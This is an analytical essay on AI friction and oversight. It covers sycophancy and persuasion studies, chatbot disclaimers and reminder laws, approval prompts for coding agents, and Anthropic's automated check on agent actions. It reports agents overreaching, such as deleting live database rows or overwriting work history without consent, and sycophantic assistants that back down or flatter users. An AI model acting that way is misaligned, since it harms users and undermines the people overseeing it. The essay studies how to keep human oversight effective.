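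Real training is more complicated, and developers also reward accuracy, which can discourage sycophancy. But *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) likewise cites research that traces sycophancy partly to preference data that reward agreeable answers. Cheng and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to remove sycophancy because it encourages people to come back.

Developers could instead ask for ratings after people learn how a decision turned out. An owner who has just discovered a fraud will value the objection they found annoying that morning. But in the earlier example, 70% of the objections concerned honest changes of account, and owners may rate those objections poorly even if a check was sensible. Developers would therefore have to adjust the ratings to account for how large a loss a good objection prevents, as well as how often objections prove correct.

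### The danger of persuasive objections

An assistant that argues well can also talk people out of good decisions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points.

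Velez and colleagues find this partly reassuring, because a chatbot can't force people into a political debate. An assistant that handles payments has an easier task because it can object just as the owner is deciding, on the subject the owner is already thinking about. It is unclear whether people yield as easily over their own money as over economic policy.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, largely because it supplied more information faster. That advantage doesn't depend on the AI being right. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A busy owner can't check a dozen facts that arrive in a few seconds, and may give in because there are so many.

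In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), almost 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. Participants trusted the AI more when it had promoted the conspiracy.

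Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs. The instruction would help less with mistakes, such as when an assistant misreads an old invoice and could then tell the user that the supplier's account has changed.

Such mistakes can have lasting effects if nobody corrects them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. An owner who loses confidence in an honest supplier after an assistant's mistaken objection might stay suspicious of the supplier's next few invoices.

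### What if the user was right?

Nemeth argues that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, because it makes people look for more information. People benefit only if they do this before they decide. If they give in to a mistaken objection instead, they replace a good decision with a bad one.

Suppose the assistant objects to 100 payments of $8,400 each to changed accounts, of which five are fraudulent, and the owner follows its advice 80% of the time. If it advises refusing payment, the owner stops four frauds, worth $33,600, but leaves 76 genuine bills unpaid. If it advises calling the supplier first, and each call settles whether the new account is genuine, the owner stops the same four frauds and pays the 76 bills after a short delay. At $20 each, the 80 calls cost $1,600.

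When the assistant can't be sure, it should recommend a check rather than give a verdict. A wrong objection then does little harm, and the user can decide based on evidence from outside the conversation instead of on who argued better. This is harder when no quick check exists, as with advice to leave a job, but the assistant can at least say which facts would change its view.

### Two replies to the invoice

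The owner has asked the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. A generic caution might read:

> Changed bank details can be a sign of fraud, and I can't guarantee that this invoice is genuine. You may want to verify the details before paying.

A specific objection might read:

> I'd hold this payment for now. The invoice gives an account ending in 4471, but for three years you have paid this supplier at one ending in 2093. The supplier may well have changed banks, but it has never announced a change by email before. Could you call the number in your records, not the one on the invoice, and ask them to read out the new account number? If it matches, I'll send the payment straight away.

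The caution is accurate, but it would apply to any changed account, so, like a fixed disclaimer, it gives the owner almost no information about this one. The objection contains facts that the owner can compare in seconds. In Sabouri and colleagues' study, people did better with the evidence than with only questions about it. The objection also includes a concession that the change may be genuine, which could make it seem less rigid.

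The objection includes a safe way to check and the result that would settle the matter. "Verify the information" would leave the owner to work out how, and they might call the fraudster's number. The objection's last sentence also makes the assistant like a sincere dissenter in one way, because the owner can change its position with evidence.

The owner may push back on the assistant instead of calling. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the instructions for the most sycophantic assistant include "If the user pushes back on something you said, back down." An assistant trained to please might back down without being told to. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices who solved problems with chatbots, reports that some users found it futile to keep asking "are you sure?" because the answers only became more sycophantic.

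The assistant should drop an objection because of new evidence, not because the owner is annoyed. If the owner replies, "I know these people, just pay it," that adds no new evidence, because a criminal may control an honest supplier's mailbox. The assistant can explain this once, but if it keeps repeating the objection, the owner may learn to ignore it, as some of the groups studied by Chiang and colleagues did. If the owner replies, "I visited their office yesterday and they gave me the new account number," the assistant should compare that number with the invoice and, if they match, drop the objection.

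## Do disclaimers and timed reminders in chatbots work?

Most friction in today's chatbots is more like the generic caution about the invoice than the specific objection. ChatGPT displays a notice under its input box that it can make mistakes. Some models respond to questions about symptoms with a disclaimer that they are not doctors. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, and laws in New York and California require some chatbots to remind people that they are talking to a machine.

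Disclaimers and timed reminders may be meant to tell people a fact or to change what they do, such as getting them to check an answer or close the app. Disclosure can succeed even if people ignore the message after the first day, because by then they know what it says, but a message meant to change behaviour has to work each time it appears.

The line about mistakes applies equally to every reply, so it is at best disclosure. A post on the Oxford Uehiro blog asks whether the line is enough to protect people from treating chatbots as human, and concedes that even an intervention designed for that purpose may fail. More specific messages can change behaviour. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, the message about the model's accuracy by topic probably did so.

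### Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 language models 500 common patient questions, three times each. They looked for explicit disclaimers that the model is not a medical professional and that its answer doesn't replace professional advice. The 2022 model gave this disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for early 2025 models.

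The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. But disclaimers also declined across successive OpenAI models. When asked to interpret mammograms, GPT-4 Turbo from 2023 added a disclaimer 34% of the time, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o never did.

For medical images, the paper reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure doesn't match its results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 2025, included disclaimers in 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of those about mammograms and skin images. The four 2025 models, weighted equally, average about 10%.

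Even when disclaimers were common, they were often missing where a mistake could be dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

It is harder to tell whether patients lost much, because Sharma and colleagues measured how often disclaimers appeared, not how readers responded to them. They also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so a reply such as "have a bleeding mole examined this week" would count as having none, although it gives the reader more information than "I am an AI" does. They queried the models directly, so their counts leave out any disclaimer that an app always displays alongside the answer.

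Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The two parts of this advice conflict somewhat, because people who see a disclaimer on every answer will probably stop reading it before a serious case arrives. The models that interpreted images more accurately also tended to include fewer disclaimers, which worries the researchers because accurate models still make mistakes. But if every answer carries a disclaimer to warn of error, more of those warnings will be false alarms as the model improves. It would be better to reserve the prominent message for serious cases and use it to tell the reader what to do.

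### What New York and California require

The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires a "clear and conspicuous notification" that "the user is not communicating with a human". Companies must give it when an interaction begins, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notification can be spoken or written, and the rule doesn't prescribe its exact wording or type size.

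The rule covers only AI companions. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) defines these as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer service bots and products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the workshop's payment assistant would not have to give reminders.

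California's first law on the subject, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), the text of the law, requires companies to notify adults that they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". An earlier version would have required reminders for all users, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

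California's definition of a companion chatbot includes any system "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions such as bots used only for customer service or productivity. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with a stricter law, SB 1119. The new law drops the three-hour interval and adds time limits, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

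| | New York, since November 2025 | California, since January 2026 | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must get regular reminders | All users of AI companions | Users known to be minors | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages |
| Content | The user is not talking to a human | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | The chatbot is AI; reminders about usage |
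| Interval | Start of use and every three hours | Every three hours | "Periodically" in long sessions |
| Default time limit | None | None | One hour per session, two hours a day |

California's old reminder rule ends on 1 January 2027, and the new duties begin on 1 July. For the six months in between, the state seems to have no rule requiring regular reminders for minors.

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Under SB 243, a person harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

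In October 2026, New York added a second law, which will ban 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors from January 2027, including pretending to be human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The ban on pretending changes the chatbot's behavior, so it doesn't depend on the child reading anything. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) also describes a lawsuit that eight states filed against OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. The suit relies on consumer protection law, so it may not settle much about reminders.

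### The case for reminding people

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that some users don't realise chatbots aren't real, and that researchers think reminders within the chat could help. Even one notice could correct this serious misunderstanding.

Supporters also hope that reminders will help people who already know a chatbot is an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Assemblymember Alex Bores says these people can still begin to treat it like a human, and he thinks an interruption can break the process of getting attached. The governor's announcement, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, likewise lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

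Reminders may also reach people who never meant to form a relationship with a chatbot. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes emerging policy for typically treating emotional support from AI as something people seek deliberately, when dependence can also grow out of routine use. This is a reason to extend reminders beyond New York's rules, which exclude products designed and marketed mainly as research or productivity tools.

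### Could reminders hurt lonely people?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that mandatory reminders may do nothing for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot's company, and may harm some of them. People in relationships with chatbots generally know that their companion isn't human and become attached anyway, according to UW-Milwaukee's summary of the argument, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

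*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) supports this point. The study drew on a survey of 204 people and interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app. Participants formed deep attachments even though they denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Some of the qualities that attracted them were plainly not human, such as constant availability and endless tolerance.

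In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI also made no significant difference to their judgements. But these people had read only one reply, unlike users who have talked to a companion chatbot for months.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that reminders could even strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes them feel closer to the chatbot. But if users already know that the chatbot is a machine, a reminder could only have this effect by bringing that fact back to mind. Bores relies on the same mechanism to weaken attachment, and surveys of what users know can't show which effect is stronger.

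The researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress, because someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel more alone when reminded that it isn't a person. They warn that in the most extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they cite a young person's final message expressing a wish to join the chatbot. A single message can't show that a reminder would cause such thoughts, but it is a reason to be careful with people in crisis.

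These arguments draw on related research, not on a trial of the laws. The researchers still think reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they want studies of when to send or pause them. A trial could randomly assign users of companion chatbots to different reminders, or to none where the law allows, and track their time in the app, loneliness and distress over several months.

### What OpenAI's break reminder asks of people

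In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* introduced "gentle reminders" during long sessions. The pop-up reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". According to *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI released the reminders to all users. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists them among the company's measures for people in distress, alongside better access to crisis hotlines.

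This message suggests something to do, unlike a notice that the chatbot isn't human. But neither button is labelled as ending the session. Someone who presses "This was helpful" might close the app or keep typing, so OpenAI couldn't tell from button presses whether the reminder worked. It would have to compare how long people continued with and without the reminder, and its announcement includes no such figures.

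OpenAI says it wants to help people use their attention well rather than hold it. It also says it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. A person who takes a break tonight and comes back tomorrow would count as a success by that measure, even if they were becoming dependent. A break reminder addresses session length more directly than it addresses dependence.

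### What happens by the hundredth reminder?

A New Yorker who opens a companion app every day could see the same opening notice 365 times a year, regardless of what they are doing. In the app store experiment, an unchanging warning lost much of its effect over about 71 showings, which a daily notice would reach in ten weeks. The decline might be slower with a day between notices, but the app store warning had the advantage of appearing just before a decision, and people knew what they were supposed to do about it.

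Many people will never see the three-hour reminder. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for 50 minutes at a time, five times a day, spends more than four hours with it. If each conversation counts as a separate interaction, one notice a day would satisfy the rule. People who chat for three hours without stopping may be among those who most need an interruption, but the reminder doesn't appear until those three hours have passed.

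Reminders sent at fixed intervals are also timed without regard to the conversation, so one might appear during a word game or just after someone has described a bereavement. However, New York only requires that the gap be no longer than three hours, so a company could send the reminder earlier, at a natural pause. This would partly achieve what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want, but the law doesn't let a company skip the reminder when a user is in distress.

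Repeated friction can change behaviour when people have chosen it and it comes before they start. The pause that the one sec app adds before another app opens met both conditions, and it was still working after six weeks. A companion app could similarly let people set their own stopping time and write the reminder themselves.

### Time limits for children

California's new limits depend much less on children noticing a message. From July 2027, a child's session will end after an hour by default, and only a parent can extend it, so a three-hour reminder would never appear under the default setting. The law still requires a periodic notice, in language suited to a child, that the chatbot is AI. It also bars companies from letting the chatbot claim to be human or discourage breaks.

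Companies must also test the interface on children and parents by 2028 and every two years afterwards, to check that both groups can find and use the safety features. The required tests don't measure whether children spend less time with chatbots or depend on them less. The two-hour daily limit may not ensure that they do, because it applies to each company separately, so a child who reaches it on one company's chatbot can switch to another's.

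## What happens when an AI agent keeps asking for approval?

Unlike a chatbot's scheduled reminders, an approval prompt appears when an AI agent is about to act. That timing should help, since the user has a decision to make. But one task can involve hundreds of actions, and an agent that asks about each one shows the user the same prompt over and over.

Most of the evidence comes from programmers. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits a project's files and runs commands, which can test a program, install software or delete a folder. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required approval for every file change and command, so users couldn't start a large job and walk away. A bug fix that took four file edits and five test runs would require nine approvals.

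Users could reduce the number of prompts by writing rules that let certain commands run without approval, or by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage. They could also switch the prompts off, which takes no upkeep but gives no protection.

### How often do people refuse?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

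The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Most commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a programmer who judged every prompt perfectly would approve nearly all of them. Likewise, the doctor who overrode 85% of drug alerts was right to do so.

Programmers report mixed habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of the 107 said they look more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Sorting prompts at a glance is a sensible way to save attention if users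 can recognize the dangerous ones that quickly.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

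Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. The survey can't establish causation, but it gives little reason to expect that telling people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

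### One dangerous command among many

To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because the command never ran.

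Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

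### Does the study show habituation?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work for longer without interruption. It also chose the comparison, and its announcement doesn't list the planted commands. If those commands resembled the cases its engineers designed the check to catch, the 89% figure would overstate how well the check works. But it is close to an earlier result, in which the check blocked 83% of 52 overreaching actions from real work at Anthropic.

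The 13.6% is more likely to be misleading, because the testers were not working on their own projects. In Schechter and colleagues' browser study, people heeded a bank warning more often when their own passwords were at stake. Programmers whose own files were at risk might similarly refuse more often than these testers did. Some testers may also have realized that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. The published results also don't show how often testers refused safe commands, which is needed to calculate how well they distinguished safe commands from dangerous ones.

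The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but it could have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been tired. Those who clicked quickly would also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have contained more people who had never read the prompts. Every earlier prompt had also been harmless, which would produce a cry-wolf effect. A better test would place the dangerous command at a random point, give some testers a rest beforehand, and change the look of the prompt for others.

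Habituation during the session also can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Students in the app store experiment refused most risky apps at first, but they knew which permissions to look for. The testers had to recognise dangerous commands without such help. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving requests, and others may not have understood the commands.

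Prompts to approve a command are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributed 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a prompt that names a script doesn't show what the script will do. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, including a few of those 31.

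People judge approval requests better when the requests are plain and problems are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to allow or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps.

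That is over four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. The session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests were overreach. Some of the overreach was mild. Of the 34 people who decided on every action themselves, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Still, the result makes it hard to blame approval prompts themselves. People have good reason to read each request when they get only a few, the requests are clear, and many are worth refusing.

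### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check.

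These were real projects with something at stake, which answers one objection to the study with paid testers. Some serious accidents happened despite approval prompts, presumably because the users had approved the actions involved or written rules that allowed them.

People chose their own mode, so the automated check may not have caused the difference. Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review with the check on high-stakes systems. Users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work with manual approval, which would make manual sessions look worse.

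The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose that users run 10,000 sessions in each mode and that ten in each cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, although harm was equally common. On the other hand, automated sessions can run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and would make the automated check look worse than it is. A trial that randomly assigned the mode and counted harm across all sessions would avoid these problems.

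### Why do people reject plans more often than commands?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

An agent produces far fewer plans than commands, so approving plans interrupts the user less often, and each plan deserves more time. A plan is also easier to judge, because it describes the job in ordinary language and the user knows what they wanted. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. A plan can reveal the first two problems before work begins.

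This also means the 39% and the 3% measure different things. People often reject a plan just to ask for a better one, and a plan offers more to disagree with than a command that runs tests. To compare how closely people read plans and commands, researchers would have to plant equally serious errors in both.

Developers put much of their effort into plans. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that some had several agents draft a plan and used their disagreements to find weak assumptions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between". Several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent then did.

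Relying on approval of a plan is risky because the agent can depart from it. The plan may also be written before the agent finds an important fact. If the workshop owner approves a plan to "pay this week's twelve invoices", the assistant may not yet have opened the one with the changed account. Approval should therefore cover only what the plan describes, and the assistant should come back when it finds something new. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked wanted it to check in when it left the original plan.

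### Letting safe actions run

Another response is to stop asking about actions that are safe. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and describes it in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them with software that keeps earlier versions. A separate model examines most other actions, such as commands and requests to outside services, before they run.

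The check looks for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's environment. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. When the check blocks an action, Claude tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

In Anthropic's tests, published in March, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of the 52 overreaching actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work is not consent to overwrite its history, and a workshop owner who writes "sort out this week's bills" has not agreed to pay an account the workshop has never used.

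Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic's safety data come only from Claude Code, where programmers can undo most edits. A sent email can't be undone, and money transferred to a fraudster may be lost permanently. Office work also has no obvious equivalent of the project folder, where nearly every change is harmless.

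Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful with those that remain. In one group in Yan's experiment, a model approved the plainly routine actions, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10. The model left all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of them, no better than the people who saw every prompt. An 11-minute session may have been too short for the extra prompts to tire anyone.

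Letting users write the rules themselves worked worse. Another group in the experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Yan later added some participants to this group without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

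Automated checks also take some control away from users. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or adjust. A workshop owner using such a reviewer couldn't tell whether the assistant had compared a payment with past invoices or merely found nothing alarming about it.

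Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in one study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. But examining one important change is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the day.

### The case for supporting human judgement

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers should design agents around what people need to judge well. They accept that approval prompts tire people out, but they worry more that relying on agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. As they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which pointed out that operators of an automated system lose practice and are then least prepared when it fails.

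They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents to win more of them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will check even less. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference when it may only reflect fatigue.

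Mitchell and colleagues propose some remedies that change how users make each decision. Users could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, state the assumption behind an approval, or review a finished batch of related actions instead of each one. Other remedies change the working day by adding compulsory breaks and regular practice without AI, and by ending targets that reward speed. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them, although Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

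One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to approve actions while keeping track of a plan already under way. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because reading them takes the same attention that users have run out of.

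The paper makes its argument without running a trial, and it takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation. The evidence for some of the remedies is also mixed. In the experiments with meals and with AI plans, making people think first did not clearly improve their decisions overall.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that automated checks should handle matters that need no judgement, so that people can save their attention for decisions that do. They differ mainly in how they define success. Anthropic measured how many dangerous actions got through, while Mitchell and colleagues care whether the person could still take over after a year of relying on the agent.

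Auto mode could make that harder, because users will see prompts rarely, and mainly when the check has repeatedly blocked the agent's actions. These cases will often be difficult, and the users will have had little recent practice. But approving hundreds of routine commands is poor practice too. The workshop owner would probably learn more from reviewing the week's payments in one sitting, with the old and new account numbers side by side, than from pressing "approve" on each payment as it came up.

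## When should an assistant interrupt, and how can designers tell whether users still notice?

The workshop owner can't study every payment, so a designer has to choose which ones deserve an interruption. One way is to compare what an interruption is likely to save with what it costs. People seem to make a rough comparison like this when they decide whether to check an AI's answer, but a designer has two more things to consider. Many interruptions fail to prevent the mistake, and each one can weaken the warnings that come after it. An assistant should therefore interrupt when:

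p × e × L > c + k

Here *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *e* is the chance that the interruption prevents it, and *L* is the loss if the mistake isn't prevented. The interruption also takes some of the user's time, valued at *c*, and some of the attention they would give to later warnings, valued at *k*.

Suppose a mistake would cost $2,000 and an interruption would prevent 40% of such mistakes. Each interruption costs $1.50, counting 50 cents for the user's time and $1 for their attention. Interrupting is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above $1.50 ÷ (0.4 × $2,000), or about 0.19%, which is roughly one action in 530. If habituation cuts the share of mistakes prevented to 5%, the threshold rises to 1.5%, or one action in 67.

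A designer who ignores *k* can ruin a good warning. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. While *e* is 0.4, a prompt before each $8,400 payment prevents an expected loss of $3.36, well above the 50 cents of the owner's time it costs. But if the prompts reduce *e* to 0.05, each one prevents an expected loss of only 42 cents, which is less than it costs. A warning about a changed account would also become less effective if it looked the same. If one changed account in twenty is fraudulent, that warning's value would fall from $168 to $21, barely more than the cost of the $20 phone call it recommends.

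The app store experiment gives a rough idea of how large *k* might be. Each showing of the unchanging warning cut the odds of adherence by just under 3%. For a user who heeds 70% of warnings, adherence falls by about 0.6 percentage points. If the user's later warnings concern expected losses of $200 in total, one extra prompt costs about $1.10 in lost protection, or about 50 cents if the warning is polymorphic. This estimate is only a starting point because it treats adherence as if it were *e* and ignores recovery after rest.

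The rule should also count the harm an interruption could do by stopping a good action. The hard stop on warfarin prescriptions prevented many reorders, but it also delayed treatment that patients needed. Because the rule measures losses in expected dollars, it understates the harm of a loss that would put the workshop out of business.

### What a minute of everyone's time costs

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) applies similar reasoning to security advice. It argues that advice does more harm than good unless it costs less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a person's chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. The interruption rule uses *p* × *e* in place of Δp.

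Herley's main example is the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of US internet users a year and assumed that each victim lost ten hours clearing up, which averages about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Inspecting addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Valued at twice the minimum wage, that time would cost the country $15.9 billion a year, compared with direct phishing losses of about $60 million.

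He concluded that people who ignore such advice are behaving rationally. Security experts tend to justify their advice by the worst case, such as an emptied bank account, while users respond to the usual outcome, which is that nothing bad happens. In his view, experts also overuse people's attention, a shared resource, because each new piece of advice looks useful and nobody counts the total burden. The same could happen on the owner's screen. The bank, the email program and the assistant may come from three companies, and each has little reason to care how much its prompts weaken the other two's warnings.

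The numbers are old, and the FBI's figure for business email compromise alone is now $3 billion a year. Herley also noted that banks usually refunded customers when a stranger took money from their accounts, which made the advice worth even less to them. The workshop owner would send the money personally, so a guarantee like that might not apply.

Herley's argument is strongest against advice that everyone is meant to follow every day. An assistant can interrupt only for the few payments where *p* is high, and Herley himself recommended aiming education at the people most at risk. A low *p* can also be misleading. He found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone, but he also noted that criminals avoided certificates so as not to trigger the warning. If browsers had removed the warning, attacks might have become more common.

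### Undo, grouping and budgets

For some actions, an "undo" button is a better design than a prompt because the user can reverse them. If the assistant files a delivery note in the wrong folder and the owner can fix it in a few seconds, *L* might be $2. With the other numbers from the first example, a prompt would be justified only if *p* exceeded 187%, which is impossible.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that irreversible actions, such as sending emails, deleting files and making purchases, always require approval, and that reversible ones generally don't. It also suggests more scrutiny for actions that are new or expensive, or that affect other people. This is a sensible default, but "always" is too strict for a $3 purchase. The guide also counts reading files as reversible, although a leak of their contents can't be undone.

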